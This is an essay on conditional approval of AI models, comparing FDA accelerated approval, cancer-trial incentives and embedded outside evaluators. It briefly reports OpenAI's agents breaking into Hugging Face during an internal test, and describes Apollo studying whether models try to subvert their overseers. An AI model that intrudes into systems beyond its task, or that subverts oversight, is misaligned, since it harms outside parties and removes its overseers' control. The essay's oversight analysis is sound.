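The FDA traditionally expected two convincing trials before approving a drug. By the usual statistical convention, a useless drug has about a 1-in-40 chance of passing one trial and about a 1-in-1,600 chance of passing two. In February 2026 the agency made one trial plus supporting evidence its default.

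The developer of the flaw-finding model could try to meet a similar requirement with the hospital trial described earlier, which needs about 1,900 hospitals in each group for a year. A drug's chemistry stays the same during its trial, but attackers and defenders would probably both have better AI models by the end of that year. The developer's model may then be obsolete, and the trial's result would no longer describe current attacks and defenses.

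A regulator that insisted on full proof would also have to disregard research the developer hopes to finish in five years. That is reasonable if the static benefits alone can justify the release. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI, but lists several steps they would need to take before applying it to the most advanced models.

### Early evidence first, the rest by a deadline

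The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, after people with AIDS campaigned for earlier access to experimental drugs. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness once the company has shown that the drug has an effect on a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is often whether tumours shrink, which doctors can see much sooner than whether patients live longer.

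The company then has to run a confirmatory trial, as the FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) explains. If the trial shows the benefit, the approval becomes a regular one. If it doesn't, or if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, the FDA may withdraw the drug. In the meantime, the company has to disclose any uncertainty about the benefit to doctors on the label.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, checked how often later trials confirmed the benefit. They looked at 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, so each company had had more than five years to finish its trial. In 20 cases (43%), a trial showed that patients lived longer or better. In 19 it did not, and seven still had no result.

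The FDA nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, and only ten left the market. At least nine therefore became regular approvals without evidence that patients lived longer or better. Of all 48 conversions among the drugs approved from 2013 to 2023, only 19 were based on survival. Most of the others were based on another surrogate measure, such as how long patients went before their cancer grew, and the agency converted one drug despite a negative confirmatory trial.

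An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it approved the flaw-finding model because it finds many flaws, then confirmed the approval because customers patched many of them, without anyone counting attacks. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval was also for a different use from the original. Cliff said in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that testing a drug on a different group of patients can leave the original question unanswered. He added that the FDA loses much of its leverage once it grants regular approval. Similarly, an AI developer might win approval by promising that its model will protect hospitals, then confirm that approval with results from banks.

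Of the 39 cases with a result, only about half showed the benefit that mattered most to patients. The unconfirmed drugs may still have been useful. In slower cancers, for example, later treatments can hide a drug's effect on survival. If claims about AI were confirmed at the same rate, the break-even rule would favour approval only when the expected harm was less than about half the claimed benefit.

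### What early access gained

Patients can also lose years of life while a regulator waits for proof. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 Americans covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs for 90 accelerated-approval uses. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that these patients gained a total of 76,164 years of life from earlier access. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year gained.

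Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. More than half of the patients took drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn. The estimate depends on a model that extends survival curves beyond the trial data. The model records only whether patients are alive or dead, so the estimate leaves out the side effects of drugs that didn't help the patients who took them.

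*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable account, finding that most of the accelerated-approval drugs studied had better outcomes in ordinary practice than existing treatments. Three of the four researchers work for the drug company Genentech, and comparisons outside randomised trials can mislead if doctors give the new drug to healthier patients.

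On this evidence, conditional approval did a great deal of good, but most of the benefit came from a few very successful drugs. Regulators can't identify those drugs in advance, which is a reason to let some uncertain products through and then quickly remove those that don't succeed. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial drugs tended to be confirmed soonest, and suggests that doctors and patients should treat a late trial as a warning.

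### The withdrawal of Makena

The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in February 2011. In the original trial, fewer of the women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks, and the agency thought this was reasonably likely to mean healthier babies. The confirmatory trial enrolled nearly four times as many women. It found no improvement in the babies' health and no reduction in early births. By then the drug had earned more than $1 billion, according to *Makena Withdrawal* (Brennan, 2019).

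In October 2019, an advisory committee recommended withdrawing Makena. The FDA's drug centre formally proposed the withdrawal a year later, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing. The agency took ten months to grant the hearing and another 14 to hold it. It ordered Makena off the market in April 2023 (Fortune, 2023), three and a half years after the committee's vote.

Witten's *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (2023) sets out the case for keeping Makena on the market. Covis, the Swiss company that by then owned the drug, argued that the confirmatory trial had enrolled women at lower risk, and that a subgroup of 87 women at higher risk seemed to benefit. It wanted to sell Makena to higher-risk women while it ran another trial, which it said would be easier with the drug still available. It also warned that if Makena were withdrawn, pharmacies would mix their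 own versions under weaker manufacturing rules.

The committee at the hearing voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified the benefit, and 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during a new study. The patient representative said she would find a way to get the drug if it were on sale, rather than join a trial in which she might not receive it. Another member feared that withdrawal would instead discourage women from taking part.

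Several members stressed that nobody had shown Makena to be ineffective. One said they were "basically back to square zero", where they had been before anyone had studied the drug. But the manufacturer had the burden of proof, so uncertainty was enough to justify withdrawal. In practice, the manufacturer had the benefit of the doubt during the years the procedure took.

### The 2022 reform

Congress tightened the rules on confirmatory trials in December 2022. More than a year after approval, some companies had not settled the design of their trials or enrolled any patients, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. The FDA must now set conditions for the trial by the day it approves the drug, and these may include enrolment targets and a completion date. It can refuse approval until the trial is under way. Companies have to report their progress about every 180 days,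 and the agency has to publish what they report.

The law also set out a faster procedure for withdrawal. The FDA first used it on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug whose confirmatory trial failed and appeared to show that patients taking it died sooner. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, report that the process took about seven months from proposal to decision, compared with 30 months for Makena. It might have taken longer if an advisory committee had not already considered the drug. The manufacturer proposed keeping Pepaxto on sale during further studies, perhaps for fewer patients, but the FDA refused.

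Withdrawal can still come late if the trial is slow. In September 2026 the FDA ended its 2020 approval of Zepzelca for previously treated small cell lung cancer because a confirmatory trial had not shown longer survival. The company can still sell the drug for a different use that the agency approved separately (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

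### Release first, reporting and lawsuits later

In the United States, AI developers generally release a model when they choose and answer for it afterwards. California's SB 53 requires them to report serious safety incidents, but these reports cover only harm that somebody noticed. If the flaw-finding model fails to prevent an attack on a hospital, the developer has nothing unusual to report, because hospitals suffered such attacks before the model existed.

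Companies tend to fall behind on follow-up studies once they have approval. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that many of the studies the FDA orders after approval are late. In 2021, for example, the agency approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, against the advice of some of its own experts, and required a safety study of 300 patients. Four years later, the company had enrolled 21. The FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug.

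Lawsuits give a developer a reason to prevent harm, but little reason to deliver the benefit it claimed. A hospital might sue if an intruder used the flaw-finding model against it, though it would have to find out which model the intruder had used. A hospital that the model merely failed to protect would normally have no claim, unless it was a customer to whom the developer had promised protection. Damages also can't deter a developer from risking losses far larger than everything it owns.

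Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare liability, withdrawal and prior authorisation in an economic model. They conclude that the law should use liability against activities that bring outsiders little benefit, but shield activities that bring them large benefits, because liability could discourage those activities. They also think regulators should be lenient when they require authorisation.

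An AI developer could ask for legal protection on the grounds that its model makes everyone safer. But that argument works only if the benefit to outsiders is large, and under release-first rules nobody has established that. A regulator could give the developer a reason to finish studying the benefit by offering protection from lawsuits once the benefit is confirmed.

### A conditional approval for the flaw-finding model

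A conditional approval for an AI model could start with a small trusted group and widen as evidence arrives. For the flaw-finding model, the regulator might set these terms before anyone gets access:

| Stage | Who has access | What the developer must show by the deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 teams that maintain widely used software | The teams patch at least half of the confirmed flaws within 90 days, and no details leak | 4 months |
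| 2 | 1,900 hospitals, drawn by lot from 3,800 applicants | These hospitals suffer fewer serious attacks than the other 1,900 | A further 12 months |
| 3 | Any vetted customer | The reduction in attacks persists, and misuse stays below an agreed level | Renewal every year |

The first stage uses patching as a surrogate measure, and the second measures attacks, the outcome that matters, with the lottery providing the comparison group. Obsolescence is still a problem under this schedule, but defenders start to benefit within weeks, and the regulator could let an improved version replace the original during the trial if it passed the same safety tests.

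The regulator should set the outcome measures before the results come in. Covis found its promising subgroup only after the main trial had failed. If a useless product has a 5% chance of seeming to work in any one subgroup, a company that searches 20 unrelated subgroups has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent success. The flaw-finding developer could do the same by comparing large and small hospitals, different regions and different kinds of attack until one comparison looked good.

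The approval should also expire unless the regulator renews it. With Makena, the FDA had to act to end the approval, so the drug stayed on sale during the dispute. Suppose the flaw-finding model prevents nothing but adds expected harm of 10 a year. A withdrawal that takes 30 months allows harm of 25, and one that takes seven months allows about 6. If the approval lapses on the deadline, the extra harm is close to zero and the developer wants a quick decision.

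Automatic expiry could end a useful service because of a delay the developer didn't cause, for example if hospitals are slow to report attacks. The regulator could grant one short extension for existing customers but bar new ones, so that the developer keeps its users without earning more from the delay.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects on others become clear only after they have begun, when undoing them is costly. They identify conditions in which a regulator should commit not to revisit its decision. Separating two merged companies is costly, for example. Switching off a model that runs on the developer's own servers costs much less, at least before customers depend on it, so the case for revisiting its approval is stronger.

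### Evaluators inside the companies

A regulator checking the flaw-finding model would need usage logs, customer records and research budgets that only the developer holds. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encourages developers to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

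Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

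In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers office space, company laptops and access to internal tools. METR can publish its findings without permission. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR can publicly disagree with a removal. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners in large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since big banks have whole teams of examiners.

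OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learns only from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

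Staff may also be cautious about what they tell evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

None of these arrangements is known to include a test of claimed safety benefits. Apollo, for instance, is examining four questions about risk: whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their overseers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have tried it inside the company, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

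The closest thing to a check on a dynamic effect is METR's November report on how fast Anthropic is developing AI, which Anthropic commissioned before the September pledge. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, says METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is relevant to the harm from acceleration, which Anthropic did not quantify in its own risk-benefit determination. It also suggests that outsiders with internal data can estimate effects that nobody could measure from public records.

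But Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold them from the public, but not from a regulator who can keep them confidential.

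With the same access, an evaluator could use the budgets, incident records and internal documents described earlier to test much of what developers say about benefits. The evaluator would also need people who understand hospitals or software maintenance, because most of the evidence about attacks is held outside the developer's organization.

### Powers to restrict or withdraw

An evaluator can publish a bad result, but someone else has to act on it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

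These powers resemble the FDA's power to withdraw a drug, but the grounds differ. The Commission acts when a provider breaks its duties or a model poses a systemic risk. If the flaw-finding developer met its duties and kept the risk acceptable, the Commission would have no reason to intervene merely because attacks had not fallen as promised.

Anthropic (2026) proposed something similar for the United States in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. A government agency could fine a developer, stop it from releasing further models, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. It could act if required reports were missing, if the outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked sufficient access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. To stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators, the agency could rate evaluators and assign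 the best ones at random. The framework has no equivalent remedy for a benefit that fails to appear.

A legislature could close this gap without making every developer prove a benefit. It would only need to say that when a developer relies on a claimed safety benefit to justify a risk, the benefit becomes a condition of the approval.

### When conditional approval can't work

Conditional approval depends on the regulator being able to withdraw the product. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and remove its filters, so neither an expiry date nor a recall order has much effect. The regulator should therefore require full proof before publication. A trial on the developer's own servers can supply part of that proof, but the model in the trial has filters and monitoring, so the results are weak evidence of what people will do with a copy that has neither.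 Thieves could also steal the weights during the trial, so security should be one of the conditions for starting it.

Customers may come to depend on a model they can reach only through the developer. If hospitals dismiss security staff because the flaw-finding model does their work, withdrawing it could leave the hospitals more exposed than before they adopted it. The developer could then argue that withdrawal is too dangerous, even if the model had never reduced attacks. The regulator can limit this dependence by capping the number of customers until the benefit is confirmed, and by requiring hospitals in the trial to keep enough staff to manage without the model. The regulator could also let existing customers keep access for a few months while they find a replacement.

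The most serious difficulty arises when the first clear sign of danger is a catastrophe. A small first stage reduces the risk. If full release carries a 2% chance of catastrophe each year and the risk is proportional to the number of customers, release to 1% of them carries about a 0.02% chance. But a first year without a catastrophe is then even weaker evidence of safety than it would be after a full release. Such a year is 99.98% likely, and would still be 99.8% likely if the true annual risk at full release were 20%. Before each expansion, the developer would need separate evidence that the catastrophic risk was below the regulator's ceiling, however much the model had helped defenders so far.

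Serious harm can also occur before a model is released. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Conditions that begin when customers get access would not have covered that test, so a regulator would have to apply its risk limits to training and internal use too.

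## How the tests change investment in safety work

A regulator that approves AI systems partly for their safety benefits also influences which benefits developers try to produce. If the developer of the flaw-finding model gets credit for repaired software but not for research that may produce benefits in five years, it has a reason to move staff from the research to the repairs. It may do this even if its managers think the research would prevent more harm.

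### Measured and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employers who want a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, but critics expect them to drill the basic skills the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

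Home building shows how the model works. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful and gives good advice. If the homeowner pays a bonus for speed, only time spent on speed earns the builder extra money, so the builder puts every hour into it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a careless job is worthless to the homeowner, the best contract is a flat fee with no bonus. The builder then has no financial reason to favour either task and can divide the time as the homeowner wishes. The proof assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus.

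More generally, they find that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for other tasks that compete for the same time. An AI regulator can't adopt the equivalent of a flat fee, which would be to ignore benefits, because it would then refuse some systems that make people safer.

### A developer with a fixed safety budget

Suppose a developer has 100 units of money to spend on safety, and a regulator credits only the benefits that it can verify:

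| | Static work | Dynamic work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gained per unit spent | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the gain that the regulator can verify | 90% | 20% |
| Credit per unit spent | 0.9 | 0.4 |

A developer that wants as much credit as possible spends everything on static work, which earns credit of 90 and produces 100 units of safety. Spending the same money on dynamic work would have produced 200 units of safety but earned credit of only 40.

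Dynamic work earns equal credit when the regulator credits 45% of its yield, because 0.45 × 2 = 0.9. The regulator can therefore remove the distortion by raising the credited share from 20% to 45%, without verifying most of the dynamic benefit.

Real developers are unlikely to put all their money into one kind of work, because they fund the best projects of each kind first and later ones add less. Suppose that spending x on static work yields 10√x units of safety and spending y on dynamic work yields 20√y. With a budget of 100, the best split is 20 for static work and 80 for dynamic work, which produces about 224 units of safety. A developer seeking credit maximises 9√x + 4√y, so it spends about 84 on static work and 16 on dynamic work, which produces about 173 units, or 23% less. The developer still funds some long-term research, so an outsider who knew only that it had a research programme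 would not notice the problem.

How much the regulator should reward static work also depends on whether it displaces the other kind. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if the employer can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all, and the worker does some of both, the best reward for a unit of the first task is

v₁ − k × v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the values of one more unit of each task, and k is how much of the second task the worker drops for each extra unit of the first. With values of 1 and 2, the best reward is 0.5 if a unit of static work displaces a quarter of a unit of dynamic work, and zero if it displaces half a unit.

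If static work makes dynamic work easier, k is negative and the best reward is more than the static work itself is worth. In AI, static work could plausibly make dynamic work either harder or easier. Repairing software and studying deception may need the same scarce engineers and chips, but the records a developer keeps while monitoring its customers may also be the data its researchers need.

### Credit for work that nobody checks

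A regulator could try to remove the distortion by accepting developers' own estimates of their dynamic benefits. Each unit of dynamic work would then earn a credit of 2, compared with 0.9 for static work. But a developer could earn the same credit by describing the research without doing it.

Suppose a research project costs $10 million and the credit for it is worth $30 million to the developer. A developer that does the work gains $20 million. One that skips it gains $30 million unless an auditor finds out, in which case it gets nothing. If auditors catch a fraction q of the developers that skip the work, honesty pays when

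20 > 30 × (1 − q),

so auditors have to catch more than a third of them. If the regulator also fines those it catches $70 million, auditors need to catch only more than a tenth.

A developer that passes the audit could still have chosen the cheapest project that fits the description. The regulator would then credit 2 units of safety for work that might yield none.

When a system's risks are high, giving a claimed safety benefit too much credit is worse than giving it too little, because the regulator may approve a dangerous system based on a benefit that doesn't exist.

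### Evidence from cancer research

The best evidence that proof requirements change the direction of research comes from medicine. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) investigates whether drug companies neglect cancers that require long trials. A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer. The trial can be short if most patients die within a year or two, but it can take more than a decade if most survive that long.

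Two trials of prostate cancer treatments published in 2011 illustrate the difference. A private company paid for one, which enrolled men whose cancer had spread, followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The American government's National Cancer Institute paid for the other, which enrolled men with early cancer, followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years.

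Patents make slow trials less profitable. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before testing a drug on people. If a company filed just before its trial began, a three-year trial would leave it 17 years of protected sales, and an 18-year trial would leave it two. Companies may also be more impatient for profits than society should be. Budish and colleagues could not determine whether patents or impatience matters more.

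They combined a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients survived, and sorted both by type of cancer and how far it had spread. This gave them 201 groups of patients. Overall, the number of trials falls as survival improves:

| Stage of cancer at diagnosis | Patients alive after five years | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Spread to distant parts of the body | About 10% | 11,923 |
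| Spread to nearby tissue | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Still in one place | About 70% | 6,083 |

Only about 500 trials tried to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, those with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 8.7% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients, or for the years of life lost to each cancer, made little difference.

#### Why the cause is probably the length of trials

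Early cancers might be harder to treat, or patients with a few months to live might be willing to pay more for a drug. To test these explanations, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, cancers of the blood and lymph. Regulators have long accepted blood cell counts and similar signs as surrogate measures for these diseases, which shortens the trials. In their sample of approved drugs, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53% of the others.

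Blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. Unlike for other cancers, the number of trials also didn't fall as survival improved. If weak demand or difficult science explained the neglect of early cancers, blood cancers should have shown the same pattern.

Blood cancers have more trials than equally deadly cancers only when patients live long enough for a surrogate to save time. If blood cancers attracted research for another reason, such as being easier to treat, the deadliest ones should also have more trials, and they don't. This makes it much more likely that shorter trials caused the extra research.

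A socially minded planner would also prefer quick projects, other things being equal, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that companies invest too little in slow ones. Budish and colleagues therefore compared privately and publicly funded trials. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher went with 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones. Among trials with a listed sponsor, nearly all those that lasted more than 20 years had public funding. The registry listed no sponsor for about half of all trials, but this would bias the comparison only if sponsors were missing more often at some survival rates than at others.

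They also found that all six drugs American regulators had approved to prevent cancer had relied on either a surrogate measure or publicly funded trials.

#### The estimated loss

Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for the slower blood cancers than for other slow cancers. Budish and colleagues used this gap to estimate how many years of life patients lost because most trials take so long. If other cancers had followed the pattern of blood cancers, their five-year survival rates in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. In the data, going from no chance of surviving five years to certainty added 8.1 years of life, so each patient lost

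0.132 × 8.1 = 1.07 years.

The method, applied to each type of cancer, gives a total of about 890,000 years of life for Americans diagnosed in 2003, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70,000 to 1.7 million. At $100,000 a year, that total is worth $89 billion, with an interval from $7 billion to $172 billion.

Budish and colleagues call the estimate "rough at best". It also doesn't measure how much life patients lose because companies are too impatient, since faster trials would help patients even if companies chose their projects perfectly. Williams (2019) says in her slides on the study, *What inventions are we missing?*, that the evidence bears directly on surrogate measures and research subsidies but not on patents.

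For AI, the direction of the effect is more useful than its size, because most AI developers, unlike drug companies, can release a product without proving a benefit. The cancer study also concerns delays in getting evidence, while long-term AI safety research has the further problem that the evidence may never be clear.

A regulator could easily create the drug companies' problem by accident, though. Under the yearly renewals suggested for the flaw-finding model, a five-year research project would have nothing to show at the first four renewals. A developer worried about the next renewal would have good reason to choose a project that finished within the year.

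### Economic models of AI safety investment

Rules can also change which company does the safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for use in medicine. Each can invest in safety, and they share the revenue. In the model, a weak safety requirement that applies only to the specialist can make the finished product less safe.

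A simple case of their model shows why. Suppose each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1 and each company's profit is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. A regulator then requires the specialist to bring the product up to at least 0.8, which is below its current level. The general-purpose developer can now add nothing, knowing that the specialist will have to reach 0.8 by itself. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.8, the specialist's falls to 0.16, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.8.

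A regulator can prevent this by setting requirements for both companies. If it requires 0.6 from the developer and 1.2 from the finished product, each company adds 0.6 and makes a profit of 0.84. The product is safer and both companies earn more than they did without regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its share. In the flaw-finding example, the developer might similarly do less if the regulator put every duty on the hospitals using the model.

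*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does not find this backfiring effect. In Tsoy's model, several competing companies use one provider's AI system. Minimum standards for either the provider or its customers never reduce total safety investment while everyone stays in the market, although very strict ones can drive the provider out. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Whether weak rules would backfire in practice therefore depends on industry details that neither model settles.

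Tsoy's provider may still invest too little, because its safety work benefits every customer and it can't collect the full value in fees. Suppose a safety improvement would cost the provider 6 and be worth 1 to each of ten customers. If the provider could recover only half of the total value of 10 through higher fees, it would earn only 5 and wouldn't make the improvement. This problem is likely to be worse for dynamic safety benefits than for static ones, because many of the people dynamic benefits protect aren't customers.

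Both models treat safety as a quantity that the regulator can observe and enforce, so they leave out the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, in which developers move money from work that is hard to verify to work that is easy to verify. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. Neither paper uses data on how AI developers divide their safety budgets, so they can't show how large the shift is in practice.

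### Anthropic's attempt to make long-term work checkable

A developer can make long-term work easier to verify by saying in advance what it will finish and when. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists safety projects with target dates. Anthropic hopes that publishing them will act as a "forcing function", meaning that it will push different parts of the company to give the work priority and coordinate. As of 5 May 2026, the goals included these:

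| Goal | Target | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Share policy proposals for managing AI risks across the industry | July 2026 | The proposals themselves |
| Test its own safeguards better than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme do | January 2027 | A count of the weaknesses each method finds |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | January 2027 | A sample of investigations, with the hours people spent on each |
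| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | July 2027 | An evaluator with access to the full list |

An outsider could check the first goal, but checking the others would require information from inside the company. Anthropic has also removed some details from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers. Its staff, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the full version. An evaluator working inside the company could check the goals against that version and publish only whether Anthropic had met them.

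Reaching these goals would show that Anthropic had done the work, but not how much harm it had prevented. A faster method of investigating attacks might stop many of them or very few. Dated goals are still better than the list of activities in Anthropic's February Risk Report, because the company can fail to meet them.

By May, Anthropic had reported completing two goals. It had chosen two "moonshot" security projects, which explore ambitious and possibly unconventional defences, and written an internal report on how keeping data for longer or shorter periods could improve its safeguards. It had planned to announce whether it would set a new goal on data retention. It announced that it would not, saying that it was carrying out a major project on the subject anyway and didn't think a deadline would help.

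Anthropic also postponed the first phase of the moonshot work from 15 May to 30 September. It wanted to put the staff and money into the list of ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated computer networks, one of the ideas under study, would be feasible within one or two years.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of shift, since small improvements are easier to count than progress on an unconventional idea. But a sensible manager would also make this change after learning that the unconventional idea was less promising. One decision isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, though a pattern of postponing only the long-term projects would be stronger evidence of a distortion. The public record at least lets outsiders see the change and ask about it.

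### Milestones set in advance

A regulator could build on the roadmap by giving credit for milestones agreed with the developer beforehand. In the budget example, the regulator can verify 20% of the dynamic benefit. Milestones that let it verify another 25% would bring the total to 45%, the level at which dynamic work is as attractive to the developer as static work.

The flaw-finding developer might promise to test a new method for detecting sabotaged repairs, first on small models within six months and then on its main model within a year, and to have outside engineers try to defeat the method within 18 months. Each result would change the estimated chance that the research will succeed, so the regulator could raise or lower the credit after each one.

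Milestones can distort research as well. A developer that chooses its own milestones will prefer easy ones, and researchers who have to reach a target may avoid risky ideas. The regulator could reduce the second problem by crediting a well-run experiment even if the method fails. A clear negative result is useful because it stops other developers from wasting money on the same idea. If the regulator credited only success, the developer would have a reason to hide failures or to test only methods it already knew would work.

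The developer should also be able to change its milestones when it learns something new, as Anthropic did. An independent evaluator could decide whether the reason for the change is good enough for the developer to keep its credit. Without this review, a developer could replace difficult milestones with easier ones just before the deadline.

### Better early measures

Budish and colleagues cite heart disease as a case where surrogate measures helped long-term research. The Framingham Heart Study, which the American government funded for decades, found that high blood pressure and high cholesterol were major risk factors. Later trials helped confirm that these measures were useful guides, and regulators accepted them. Companies could then test whether drugs lowered blood pressure or cholesterol, without waiting for heart attacks. The age-adjusted death rate from heart disease has halved since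 1968, and researchers credit much of the fall to drugs, most of which reached the market after tests of this kind.

No single company had much reason to pay for the Framingham study, since its competitors could use the results too. The American Economic Association's summary of the cancer research, *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), reports the conclusion that establishing more surrogates could greatly benefit future patients. Similarly, if a public body established which early signs predict that a safety method will still work in more powerful AI models, every developer and regulator could use the findings.

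But a surrogate can mislead. Levels of the protein PSA rise with the extent of prostate cancer, but PSA doesn't drive the disease, so a drug that lowers PSA may not help anyone live longer. According to *Analysis of the characteristics and the degree of pragmatism*, a study of cancer trials, most surrogates now in use have not been validated as predictors of survival or quality of life. The commentary *Cancer medicines* argues that drug companies favour whichever surrogate gets a product to market fastest, whether or not it is valid.

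Even blood cancers, the success story in Budish and colleagues' study, give some cause for concern. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers* found that only 12% of trials in these cancers used survival as their main outcome, compared with 35% for solid tumours. Patients' long survival may explain part of the difference but, according to the paper, is probably not an adequate justification. Budish and colleagues found that survival did improve in the blood cancers where surrogates had encouraged research, which suggests that the older surrogates worked but doesn't show that newer ones do.

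In the budget example, a surrogate that let the regulator credit 60% of the dynamic benefit would raise the credit for dynamic work from 0.4 to 1.2, and the developer would switch to it. If the surrogate was valid, each unit of money would then yield twice as much safety. If it was unrelated to safety, the developer would have moved its budget from work that yields 1 to work that yields nothing. This danger is known in AI, where many safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability.

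A regulator should check that a surrogate measure predicts failures in use before relying on it. It could take safety methods that developers adopted two or three years ago, compare their early scores with the failures that later models showed in use, and drop any measure on which better scores didn't predict fewer failures. It would have to repeat the check as models changed, because a measure that worked for chatbots might not work for systems that act on their own for days.

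### Separate funding for long-term research

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An employer can then give strong incentives to the worker whose results are easy to measure and a fixed salary to the other, without one task drawing effort away from the other.

For AI safety, this would mean rewarding developers mainly for static benefits and paying universities, public institutes or non-profit groups to do the long-term research. A developer would gain little by exaggerating its dynamic benefits because they would have little effect on whether it won approval. Tsoy considers subsidies for AI companies' own safety work and suggests that the government could partly fund them by taxing the companies that benefit.

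The cancer data support public funding, but they also show its limits. Slow trials deterred public funders less than they deterred companies, but public funders also ran fewer trials for patients with better survival. Officials also have to renew budgets and report results. Budish and colleagues note that public funders may have been filling gaps that companies left. If so, more public money could lead companies to leave even more of the trials to public funders. A funder should therefore ask what companies would do without the grant.

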